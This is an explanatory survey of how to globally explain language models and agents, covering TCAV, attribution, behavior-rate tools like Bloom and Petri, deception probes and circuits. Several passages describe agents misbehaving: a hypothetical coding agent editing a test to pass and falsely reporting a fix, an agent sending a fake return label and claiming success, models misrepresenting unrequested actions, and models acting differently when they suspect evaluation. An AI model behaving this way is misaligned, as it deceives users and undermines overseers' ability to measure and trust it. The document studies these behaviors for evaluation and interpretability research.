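# What a global explanation of a generative model or agent should describe

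## What output classes did for global explanation

A machine learning model turns inputs into outputs using millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell why it behaves as it does just by reading them. Research on explainability, or interpretability, tries to give people a usable account of the model. A local explanation covers one output, such as why the model labeled a particular photograph a zebra. A global explanation covers the model's behavior across its inputs, such as what generally makes it label photographs as zebras. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines the difference formally, treating an explanation as a simple model that imitates the complicated one. A local explanation has to imitate it well only close to one input, while a global explanation has to do so over the whole region of inputs for which people intend to use the model.

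The zebra question presupposes a classifier. An image classifier takes in the pixels of a photograph, computes a score for every label on a fixed list, and outputs the label with the highest score. The labels on the list are its output classes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) defines a global explanation as one that holds for a class and not just for a single data point. Commercial tools also organize explanations by class. Google Cloud's documentation page *The ML.GLOBAL_EXPLAIN function* describes a command that pools many local explanations into a global one and, if the user asks, lists the ten most important features for each class. The class is then the unit of explanation, meaning that a global explanation has one entry for each class.

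### A class-level method, step by step

Kim and colleagues' method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), measures how much a concept such as stripes matters to a class such as zebra. It uses a neural network's activations. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer of the network produces for a given input (in a language model, a piece of text). Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a property like stripedness may increase along a direction, or vector, in that space.

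The analyst gathers examples of the concept, say thirty photographs of striped things, and thirty random photographs, then runs all sixty through the network and records the activations at one layer. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of activations, but suppose this one has two, which average (5, 4) for the striped photographs and (1, 1) for the random ones. Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate the two groups and take the vector perpendicular to its boundary. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) also describes a simpler variant, which subtracts the random average from the striped one. Here that gives a stripes direction of (4, 3), or (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to length one.

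Next come the zebras. For each zebra photograph the analyst computes the gradient of the zebra score, that is, how fast the score rises as each of the two activation numbers rises. Multiplying the gradient by the direction, number by number, and adding up the products gives the slope of the zebra score along stripes. With five invented photographs:

| Zebra photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Slope along stripes | Rises? |
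|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.46 | yes |
| 2 | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.10 | yes |
| 3 | (−0.3, 0.2) | −0.12 | no |
| 4 | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.32 | yes |
| 5 | (0.4, −0.5) | 0.02 | yes |

The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images with a positive slope, here four out of five, or 0.8. Any two sets of photographs yield some direction, even a meaningless one, so the analyst repeats the procedure with new random photographs, typically 500 times, and keeps the concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

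On two widely used image networks, TCAV confirmed that red matters to the class "fire engine" and stripes to "zebra". It also showed that a "female" concept mattered to "apron", although none of the labels referred to gender. Kim and colleagues also ran a more telling test, one with a known answer. They trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, some of them wrong, and then removed the captions. If accuracy held up, the network had been relying on the picture. TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people instead used saliency maps, which are local explanations that highlight the most influential pixels, to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

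Later work has found problems with the concept side of the method. In the table, photograph 5 counts as a full "yes" even though its slope is only 0.02. If the stripes direction tilts slightly, to (0.77, 0.64), that slope turns negative and the score falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that a practitioner may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another for the same model and concept. Using more random examples makes the direction more stable, but Schnoor and colleagues point out that the score for a concept with almost no influence stays random no matter how much data is used. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, add that a direction can carry several concepts, so a vector labeled "striped" may also encode "red".

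Two tools from this procedure have outlived it. The small classifier that reads stripes off the activations is an example of a probe. And an engineer can add a direction to a model's activations while it runs, or subtract it, and watch the output shift, which is known as steering; Wenkmann and Garreau mention its use on language models to control traits such as honesty. Neither needs a list of output classes. (Nor do sparse autoencoders, which learn a large stock of directions without an analyst's examples.)

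### What nobody had to argue for

These disputes are all about stripes, and no one disputes the class "zebra". The list of classes is finite, so a reader of the complete global explanation knows how many entries to expect. The designers fixed the list before training, so the person explaining the model cannot tailor it to suit the findings. Every output falls under exactly one class because the network cannot return anything else.

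Researchers can also check each answer against a label, and so connect an explanation with an error. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1 the score for aneurysms was fairly high, though doctors associate that sign with a higher grade. They could connect this score with an error because they had the correct grades, which showed that the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The expert they consulted said she would want to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight for grade 1.

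However, an output class can group together outputs that have different causes. A network might label some photographs "zebra" because of the stripes and others because of the dry grass behind the animal, and a single entry for the class would blend the two. Even so, the class gave everyone the same place to start looking.

### When the output is text

A language model produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system draws one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each step is formally a classification, with a finite set of tokens as the classes. Mindful Modeler's newsletter post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* argues that the older methods therefore still apply. GPT-2 had 50,257 tokens and some current models have more than 200,000, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026).

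One could therefore run TCAV on a vocabulary of, say, 100,000 tokens and get 100,000 entries, but they would explain very little of the model's behavior. The entry for "No" would combine refusals, correct answers to yes-or-no questions and lines of dialogue in a story, while refusals that start with "Sorry" or "I" would be in other entries.

Taking whole texts as the classes fails for the opposite reason. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, notes that a classifier over a thousand labels can be specified by listing a thousand probabilities, whereas a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^470 texts of a hundred tokens. TCAV counts over the images in a class, but almost none of these texts will ever occur twice, so nearly every class would have at most one member.

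The remaining option is to explain an output token by token. Mindful Modeler gives an example with an eight-token question and a six-token answer. Every input token gets a value for every output token, so the table has 8 × 6 = 48 entries. A 1,000-token prompt with a 500-token answer would need 500,000 entries. The post uses Shapley values, a technique that switches parts of the input on and off in many combinations and averages the effect of each part. By the post's estimate, this takes a couple of hundred model calls or more per explained token. At 200 calls per token, explaining the 500-token answer would take 100,000 calls, and the result would still be a local explanation, covering only that one exchange.

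The table is also ambiguous, because every generated token becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help predict that an adjective comes next, while "black" accounts for which adjective it is. On 120 short factual questions, Nguyen found that an average of 29% of the attribution fell on tokens the model had just written and 25% on the question, with most of the rest on formatting tokens. When Nguyen held the written tokens fixed and attributed only to the prompt, the ranking of prompt tokens changed. Its Spearman correlation with the earlier ranking was 0.63, where 1 means identical order. The ambiguity doesn't depend on these figures, which come from one attribution method and answers of at most 16 tokens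 and so may not carry over to long texts.

### Scoring the whole output with one number

A natural repair is to turn the entire answer into a single number and explain that. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, built a framework named MExGen for this purpose. It rests on what they call scalarizers, functions that map an output text to a number. If the model's probabilities are available, the number is the average log probability of the original answer:

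S(x) = (1/ℓ) · Σ log p(token t | input x, earlier tokens), summed over the ℓ tokens of the answer.

MExGen scores a sentence in the source document by deleting it and measuring how much the average log probability of the tokens in the model's original answer falls. For example, if a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the average log probability is −0.34. If deleting a sentence changes those probabilities to 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, the average falls to −0.92, so the sentence gets a score of 0.58. MExGen also offers more elaborate schemes that delete several parts together. For an answer of length one, the formula reduces to the log probability of a class, so the classifier is a special case. When a company exposes only the text of its model's answers, MExGen instead generates a new answer from the altered input and measures how similar it is to the original.

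The repair restores a single quantity to explain, but many quantities could serve, and the choice changes the explanation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that log probability ranked the parts of an input noticeably differently from similarity measures. Log probability was the most robust across different metrics in their automated tests, and they recommend it where it is available. Yet in their survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, significantly more people judged a similarity measure, BERTScore, to be the more faithful. Nguyen found that even three versions of the same quantity (a token's raw score, its probability and the logarithm of its probability) produced rankings of the prompt that correlated at only 0.47 to 0.62.

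With a classifier, a label could help settle such a disagreement. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that open-ended text has no gold-standard attributions, so it instead compares its explanations with the judgments of other language models.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues are clear that MExGen gives only local explanations, because the log probability of a particular summary describes only that summary. A general explanation needs a score that means the same thing for every answer, such as how flattering the answer is. But an analyst who writes a flattery score has already decided that flattery belongs in the explanation. Choosing the score therefore also chooses the unit of explanation, and the method doesn't help with that choice. Survey writers have tended to leave the question open. *Explainable artificial intelligence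 (XAI)* (2025), for example, describes global explanation of a language model as insight into the general decision logic of the whole model, but doesn't say what entries the explanation would contain.

### When the output is a chain of actions

Many language models now work as agents, pursuing a task over many steps by calling tools such as a web browser or a code editor and reacting to the results. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, argue that explanations of agents should therefore explain the trajectory, the full sequence of states, actions and observations. They had a language model check runs of an airline customer-service agent against six written criteria, such as choosing the right tool. The agent lost track of the state of the task 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones. They report that feature attribution could rank the criteria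 by overall importance but could not locate what went wrong in a given run.

That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the study applied attribution to a small statistical model of the criteria and never to the agent's own network. The study does show how much now depends on the analyst. Someone had to write the six criteria, and the analysis would miss any failure that none of them describes. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) depends on the analyst in the same way. It traces a "target behavior" back to the steps that contributed to it, so someone has to name the behavior before the analysis can start.

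In a hypothetical case, an engineer asks a coding agent to repair a function that fails a test. The agent changes the test's expected value so that the test passes, leaves the function unchanged, and reports that the bug is fixed. A token-level account could trace each character of the edit, but the engineer wants to know what kind of behavior this is and where else to expect it.

### Four tests for a unit

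Any replacement for the class needs an argument in its favor, and four tests help to compare the candidates.

Coverage is the share of a system's behavior that falls under some entry in the explanation. A classifier's output classes cover everything it returns, whereas an entry for editing tests covers only one of the coding agent's behaviors. High coverage means little by itself, because vague entries can easily achieve it. For example, "writes text" covers every output of a language model.

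A global explanation is independent of the analyst if another person studying the same system would arrive at the same entries. People chose the label "zebra", but they chose it before the model existed and trained the model to return it, so it doesn't depend on who studies the model. TCAV's concepts depend more on the analyst. In a skin cancer application, Nicolson and colleagues found that the choice of contrasting examples can substantially change what a direction means. Some researchers don't consider such dependence a defect and hold that the analyst's purpose should decide the unit.

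An entry should also be stable across contexts, picking out the same thing when the prompt, the language or the tools change. Nicolson and colleagues show that this can fail even within a single network, where directions for one concept taken from two layers have different effects on the output. For the coding agent, the question is whether whatever led it to edit a Python test also affects how it fills in a spreadsheet.

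The last test is whether an entry predicts new cases. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a local version, which judges attribution scores by whether they predict the relative effects of different deletions from the context. The global version is harder to pass. If the engineer makes the test file read-only and runs the agent again, the agent might repair the function, look for some other way to make the test pass, or report that it is stuck. An entry fails if it gives no reason to expect one of these over the others, however well it describes the original incident.

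## Behaviors as the unit

A behavior is a named tendency in what a system does, measured as a rate over many situations. The engineer whose coding agent rewrote a test instead of fixing the function could say that the agent games tests. In a global explanation organized by behavior, the entry for this tendency might read "changes the test instead of the code in 4% of repair jobs".

The main argument for using behaviors as the unit is that they are what people want to know about. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that had to return a cabinet bought online and forward the return-label email to a friend of the user. The label turned out to be unreadable, and one agent told the user so. The other created a text file with the label's filename, sent it to the friend and reported that it had sent the printable label. This second agent got the higher score for completing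 the task. Its user or a regulator would surely care more about the false report than about the score. Finding the false report required only the log of the run, so the same check works on a model whose weights are secret.

### From a description to a rate

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used language models to write test questions, a job people had mostly done by hand until then. Most of the questions had fixed answer options, so the researchers could measure a behavior by counting answers. Newer tools hold whole conversations with the model being tested.

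*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., 2025) describes an open-source tool of the same name that tests a model for a behavior in four stages. The analyst first describes the behavior, for example defining "delusional sycophancy" as an AI validating and worsening a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs. In the first stage, a language model expands on this description. In the second, it writes 100 scenarios that might bring the behavior out, such as a user who is convinced of a telepathic bond with a pet. In the third, it plays the user for five turns while the model under test replies. In the fourth, an LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs against a written standard, rates each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly it shows the behavior. The reported rate is the share of conversations that score 7 or more, so if 12 of the 100 do, the entry reads "delusional sycophancy: 12%".

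Nobody knows a model's true rate of delusional sycophancy, so Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on models with a known difference. They instructed a model to show a quirk, such as flattery, hid the instruction from the judge, and compared the results with those from the same model without the instruction. Bloom distinguished the two for nine of ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. The judge, Claude Opus 4.1, also ranked 40 transcripts much as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86.

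The number depends on the setup, though. One quirk was to become more and more cheerful over a conversation. With most models playing the user, the quirky model scored about 6 points higher than the ordinary one, but with GPT-5 in that role the gap was only 1 point.

Bloom needs someone to name the behavior first. Petri, another open-source tool from Anthropic, searches more widely. An auditor model works from short instructions for a scenario, and judges score each transcript on a fixed list of traits. *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 such instructions to produce 362 conversations per model. Researchers reading the transcripts noticed that Grok 4 would take actions nobody had requested and then misrepresent them when questioned. Anthropic cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many of the scenarios could bring out the behavior,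 which is largely arbitrary.

Petri has nevertheless become a standard tool. According to Anthropic, it has been used to help assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK government's AI Security Institute relies on it when testing whether models would sabotage AI research. Petri's third version incorporates Bloom. In May 2026, Anthropic handed the project to the nonprofit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026).

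The differences between models can be large. Zhang, Yan and colleagues ran nine models through 477 tasks in simulated everyday apps, each with some pressure to misreport, such as a corrupted file or an order from someone in authority. An LLM judge compared what the agent told the user with the log, and did not count admitted failures as deception. Among the runs it could decide, the judge found deception in 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's and none of Claude Opus 5's.

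It is less clear how far such rates carry over to other situations. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three text games with the same stages and types of action (read, talk, test or move) but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a diamond theft. They also gave the agents ten different personalities. For reading, talking and testing, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in behavior as the personality did. Agents talked most in the medical story and read most in the computer one. The models were older ones such as GPT-4o, so the ratios may have changed. Still, a rate for "asks people before consulting documents" measured in one story would have been wrong for the next, although the decisions had the same structure.

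### Looking for the behavior inside the model

An LLM judge has to read every transcript, which takes a lot of compute for a model with millions of users, and it sees only what the model wrote. A probe takes much less compute and reads the activations instead. The procedure resembles the one for stripes, with labeled transcripts in place of photographs. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) starts with 306 true facts. Each fact appears twice with its last five words removed, once after an instruction that the assistant is honest and once after an instruction that it is deceptive. The researchers record the activations over the words of the unfinished fact and fit a linear probe that separates the honest set from the deceptive one. The probe can then score any new reply, and the analyst picks a threshold above which it raises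 an alarm.

The probe is applied to identical words in both versions, so it cannot rely on vocabulary. But it may still be detecting something other than deception, such as a trace of the word "deceptive" in the instruction or the fact that the model is role-playing. Ruling this out requires testing the probe on other kinds of lie.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) ran such a test on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They trained probes on labeled honest and deceptive replies and applied them to four kinds of lie from an existing benchmark. The table shows the results for an ordinary linear probe about two-thirds of the way through the network. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

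| Kind of lie | AUROC | Lies caught at a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about itself, such as being human | 0.84 | 99% |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender, which it has to keep secret | 0.56 | 10% |
| Choosing an answer that contradicts its earlier one, under a harmful request | 0.31 | 76% |
| Denying that it knows how to do a hazardous task | 0.13 | 0% |

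The AUROC of 0.13 in the last row is worse than chance, and means the probe scored the honest reply above the lie in 87% of comparisons. In the third row, the probe caught three-quarters of the lies, but it probably flagged honest replies even more often, since it tended to score them higher. More elaborate probes did not solve the problem, and one that also accounted for interactions between activations did slightly worse on average.

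A model may still have the information when the score is below chance, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found a case where the information was clearly still there. They trained a probe on role-play in Llama-3.1-8B. It reached AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.71 on two sets of insider-trading transcripts and 0.61 on a set in which a model deliberately underperforms, whereas probes trained on the new transcripts themselves reached 0.87 to 0.95. The role-play probe had apparently learned a direction partly about role-play.

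Yoo and Skapars also found that 8 to 15 well-chosen directions from the role-play data were enough for good results on each new set, so the different kinds of deception may share something inside the model. But choosing those directions required labeled examples of the new kind of lie. When an LLM judge chose directions without such examples, it closed 78% of the gap on one set and only 25% on another.

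### Rare behaviors

Many of the behaviors that matter most are rare, and that makes even a good probe hard to use. Suppose a model deceives in 1 of 1,000 replies. A probe catches 95% of the deceptive replies and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. Over a million replies, the alarms are:

| | Replies | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 1,000 | 950 |
| Honest | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 |

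Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

That may be good enough for choosing which replies a person should read, because roughly one in twelve flagged replies will be deceptive, compared with one in a thousand overall. It is much less useful for estimating how often the model deceives. The probe flags 1.09% of replies, about eleven times the true rate of deception. An analyst who knows the probe's false-alarm rate can correct for this, but one who thinks the false-alarm rate is 1.1% when it is really 1% will conclude that the model never deceives. The same arithmetic applies to an LLM judge.

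A probe that catches 95% at this false-alarm rate would also be unusually good. Zhang, Yan and colleagues trained one to detect false claims by agents, and its AUROC was an excellent 0.979. With the threshold set for false alarms on 1% of turns, it caught 19% of the runs that contained such claims. (The probe read the activations of a second, open model as it processed the transcripts, so a probe on the agent's own activations might do better.)

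Without a probe, the analyst has to wait for the behavior to turn up. If it occurs once in 10,000 replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 trials is

1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.095,

or about 10%. Nine out of ten evaluations of that size would miss it completely. A 95% chance of seeing it takes about 30,000 trials, while a product that sends ten million replies a day would produce it about a thousand times daily. Claude Opus 5's score of zero needs the same caution. The judge reached a decision on 472 of its runs, and a clean record over 472 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6% on tasks of that kind. Scenarios designed to provoke a behavior improve the odds of catching it, but the resulting rate then describes provocations and not ordinary use.

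### Can the data supply the list?

So far somebody has always had to name the behavior, or at least the traits that the judge scores. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, tried to derive the list of traits from what agents do. They collected 345,667 trajectories and analyzed 27,803 of them, from 80 models on 12 kinds of task. A language model labeled the actions in every step, such as planning or reasoning, and a program counted different types of words. This gave 318 candidate features, such as how often planning follows evaluation.

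The researchers first kept only the features that were reproducible for the same model on the same task, which left 179. Of these, they kept the 118 for which models that scored high in one kind of task tended to score high in others. They then removed features that didn't distinguish between models, which left 79. Finally, they used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind the correlations among many measurements. It produced six dimensions: planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist.

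The two dimensions that describe actions, planful and deliberate, are the most stable. Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out a different kind of task each time, and both dimensions barely changed. They also compared the dimensions with the models' answers to a personality questionnaire. How energetic a model was in practice barely correlated (0.07) with how extraverted it rated itself. This is a good reason to study agents' behavior rather than their self-reports.

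Yet the results still depend on the analyst's choices. The action labels come from an existing taxonomy with ten groups. On a sample of 56 steps, the labeling model and a human annotator agreed only modestly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The researchers also chose the names. They call models that write "we", "please" and "thanks" "responsible", but this wording is no reason to expect those models to be more careful with a test file.

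The checks also remove much of what a safety researcher would look for. A feature for editing tests would probably fail the check across tasks, because that behavior is specific to coding. A fault that all models share equally would fail the check for differences between models. The remaining features describe how agents differ in working style but cover little of what any one agent does.

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, took their list from human psychology instead and looked for it inside a network. For each of the "Big Five" personality traits, they assembled 500 pairs of opposite reactions to the same situations. They looked for sparse autoencoder directions that were active more often for one side than the other, selected one for each trait, and used it to steer a model with 8 billion parameters. In a separate set of situations, the unsteered model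 chose the extraverted option 45% of the time. Adding the extraversion direction raised this to 66%, and subtracting the direction lowered it to 40%. In social tasks, the same steering improved the model's expressive skill but made it worse at managing details, much as research on extraverted people would suggest. Steering had little effect on openness, which moved from 52% to 54% in one direction and did not change in the other.

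The study links a named tendency to directions in the network that can shift it, and the effect carries over to new situations. A rate alone would not show this. However, the study assumes the Big Five, so its results don't show whether they are the right list of traits for a language model. Successful steering also doesn't prove that the model's ordinary choices depend on the same directions.

### When the model suspects a test

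The rate of a behavior in an evaluation predicts its rate in ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Suppose a coding agent recognizes that it is being evaluated in 80% of an evaluation's scenarios. It edits the test file in 2% of those scenarios and in 10% of the ones it mistakes for real work. The measured rate will be 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%, but the rate will be 10% for users whose tasks the agent never mistakes for an evaluation.

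Experiments provide evidence for an effect of this kind. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which researchers inserted or removed a model's reasoning about being tested, which changed how often the model acted covertly. Gupta and colleagues found a weaker sign of the effect when they measured how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored itself as a judge. The rate rose slightly when they discarded conversations that seemed unrealistic or in which the model showed awareness of the test.

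Researchers usually detect a model's awareness that it is being tested by looking for mentions of it in the model's reasoning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that such mentions were extremely rare in its evaluations, but treats the count as a lower bound because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

The obvious remedy is to make the tests more realistic. For the second version of Petri, Anthropic rewrote the scenario instructions and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back for rewriting. Together, these changes reduced Claude models' stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47%. Most models misbehaved about as often as before, which could mean that awareness had little effect on behavior, or that models were still aware but didn't say so. Several models also took less initiative, apparently because they missed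 opportunities that were harder to spot in the new scenarios, so the revision changed more than the test's realism. An add-on to the third version goes further and tests models with the system prompt and surrounding software they have in actual use.

### The same behavior for different reasons

Even an accurate rate doesn't explain why a behavior occurs. One coding agent might edit a test because the expected value looks like a typo, and another because its training rewarded passing tests by any means. Both would get the same entry, just as a classifier that relies on stripes and one that relies on dry grass could share the entry for "zebra". Zhang, Yan and colleagues deliberately leave intent out of their definition of deception, which lets a judge check every label against the log.

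If the test file were read-only, the first agent would probably report the suspected typo, while the second might look for another way to make the test pass. The engineer can't predict from a 4% rate which of these to expect.

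## Tasks as the unit

A task is a job with a standard of success, such as translating a sentence or adding two numbers. Tasks are the closest thing a language model has to output classes, because researchers can check the answers much as they checked a classifier's labels. For example, they don't need an LLM judge to check whether Cairo is the capital of Egypt. Researchers can also test an explanation against the model's performance on a task, which they can't do if they only know how often a behavior occurs. If they think certain parts of the network handle translation, they can disable those parts and see whether the translations get worse.

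### Function vectors

A model can work out a task from examples. Given "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:", it will probably continue with "Cairo", although nobody has mentioned capitals. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the place where the network represents the task itself. They concentrated on attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one token's position to another's. Their method has four steps:

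1. Run the model on many prompts with worked examples of the task, keep the ones it gets right, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer show what the task is. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. If "Cairo" goes from 5% to 12%, the head scores 0.07 on that prompt.
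3. Average these scores over many prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the highest averages. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the researchers kept 10 of 448.
4. For each task, add up the average outputs of the chosen heads. The sum is the task's function vector.

The researchers then add the vector to the model's activations, about a third of the way through the network, on a prompt with no examples, such as "Egypt:". Over six simple tasks, this raised average accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 70B, counting only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary prose. When GPT-J continued a phrase like "The word 'fast' means", it gave an antonym 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

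Those models are out of date, and later work has made it harder to see the vector as *the* representation of a task. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure with written instructions ("Map a country to its capital city") in place of examples. The top 20 heads for each kind of prompt had only 7 in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models, and only 4 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that function vectors cluster more by the format of the question than by the concept it asks about. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors failed to trigger tasks in Gemma 3 models when the prompt had no examples. A function vector therefore carries over to some new contexts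 but not to others, even when the task is the same.

Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found that some of the candidate heads support the right answer while others suppress it. Removing the suppressing heads improved accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

### Circuits

A function vector makes a model perform a task but doesn't show how the model performs it. To find out how, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of the network's parts and connections that does most of the computation for the task.

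The standard early example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". One can find the right answer, "Mary", by listing the names, crossing out any that occur twice and giving the one that remains. To see which heads mattered, the researchers ran the model on a version of the sentence with three unrelated names, copied one head's contribution from that run into the original run, and measured how much the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell.

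"Interpretability in the Wild" describes a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Some detect the repeated name, some direct attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name to the output. Backup heads copy the name only when the usual heads are disabled. This complicates testing a part by disabling it, because performance may hold up even if the model normally relies on that part.

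Researchers usually score a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how much of the model's performance remains after they disable everything else:

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

Each term is the margin by which the model scores the right answer above a wrong one. If the margin is 4 for the whole model, 3 for the circuit alone, and 0 when the circuit is disabled along with the rest of the model, the faithfulness is 0.75.

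### Where one task ends and another begins

High faithfulness doesn't show that the examples used to find a circuit belong to a single task, so a researcher who mistakes two tasks for one may not notice. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed two unrelated tasks in equal parts: adding numbers and recalling which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so neither explained the other task. But a single circuit found from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, at least as good as each task's own circuit.

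The opposite problem arises when a model does one task in several ways. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example with three names in the sentence instead of two, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. In 43 of 136 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that variant but only 0.27 on recalling the eighth.

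However, circuits with different structures can do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models copying sequences of common or rare tokens. The circuits for rare tokens looked different from those for common ones, but a core that most of them shared recovered at least 99% of their performance in all but the smallest model. Even repeated runs on the same kind of token produced different circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. Rai and colleagues' result is less vulnerable to this problem than a structural comparison would be, because they tested whether each circuit worked on the other variant. Still, only the seven pairs in which neither circuit did so are strong evidence of separate mechanisms. If one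 circuit works on both variants, its mechanism may include the other.

The size of a circuit's parts also matters. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) built circuits for six tasks in five models, once from large components (attention heads and whole blocks of neurons) and once from single neurons. They measured how much of one example's circuit recurs in at least half of the task's examples, and how much more accuracy a task loses when they disable its own circuit than when they disable another task's.

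| Parts of the circuit | Share that recurs across examples | Extra accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Large components | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The large components recur across examples of a task, but they are about as important for other tasks. The neurons are specific to the task but mostly change from one example to the next. Neither is a satisfactory description of "addition" for a global explanation. The network may instead be divided into smaller routines that many tasks share. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that part of the Mary-and-John circuit is a general routine for copying from a list of options, which the model also uses in a task about colored objects.

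### Tracing one prompt at a time

An attribution graph covers only one prompt, so building one doesn't require assuming that a task has a single circuit. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build these graphs by replacing the network's hard-to-read neurons with dictionary features, which are learned directions that often have a recognizable meaning. They record which features are active on the prompt and calculate how much each contributes to the next by multiplying its activation by the weight of the connection. For example, a "Texas" feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of weight 0.3 to a "say Austin" feature contributes 0.6 to it. They then remove the least influential features and group similar ones by hand.

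*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives an attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". It also contains a shortcut directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", as expected from the graph.

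An attribution graph explains one answer in detail. The method keeps the model's attention patterns fixed as they were on that prompt and adds correction terms for whatever the features miss. The attention patterns and correction terms both change from prompt to prompt. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### From many graphs to a global account

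A thousand graphs for questions about capitals would be a thousand local explanations. To combine them, an analyst first has to decide which parts of different graphs count as the same. This is hard even for a single output word. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve, so someone has to group the features by meaning. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model to group features. On two-step questions about capitals, it found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. They also used it to annotate 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text, but an LLM judge then picked out individual graphs for people to read and did not merge them.

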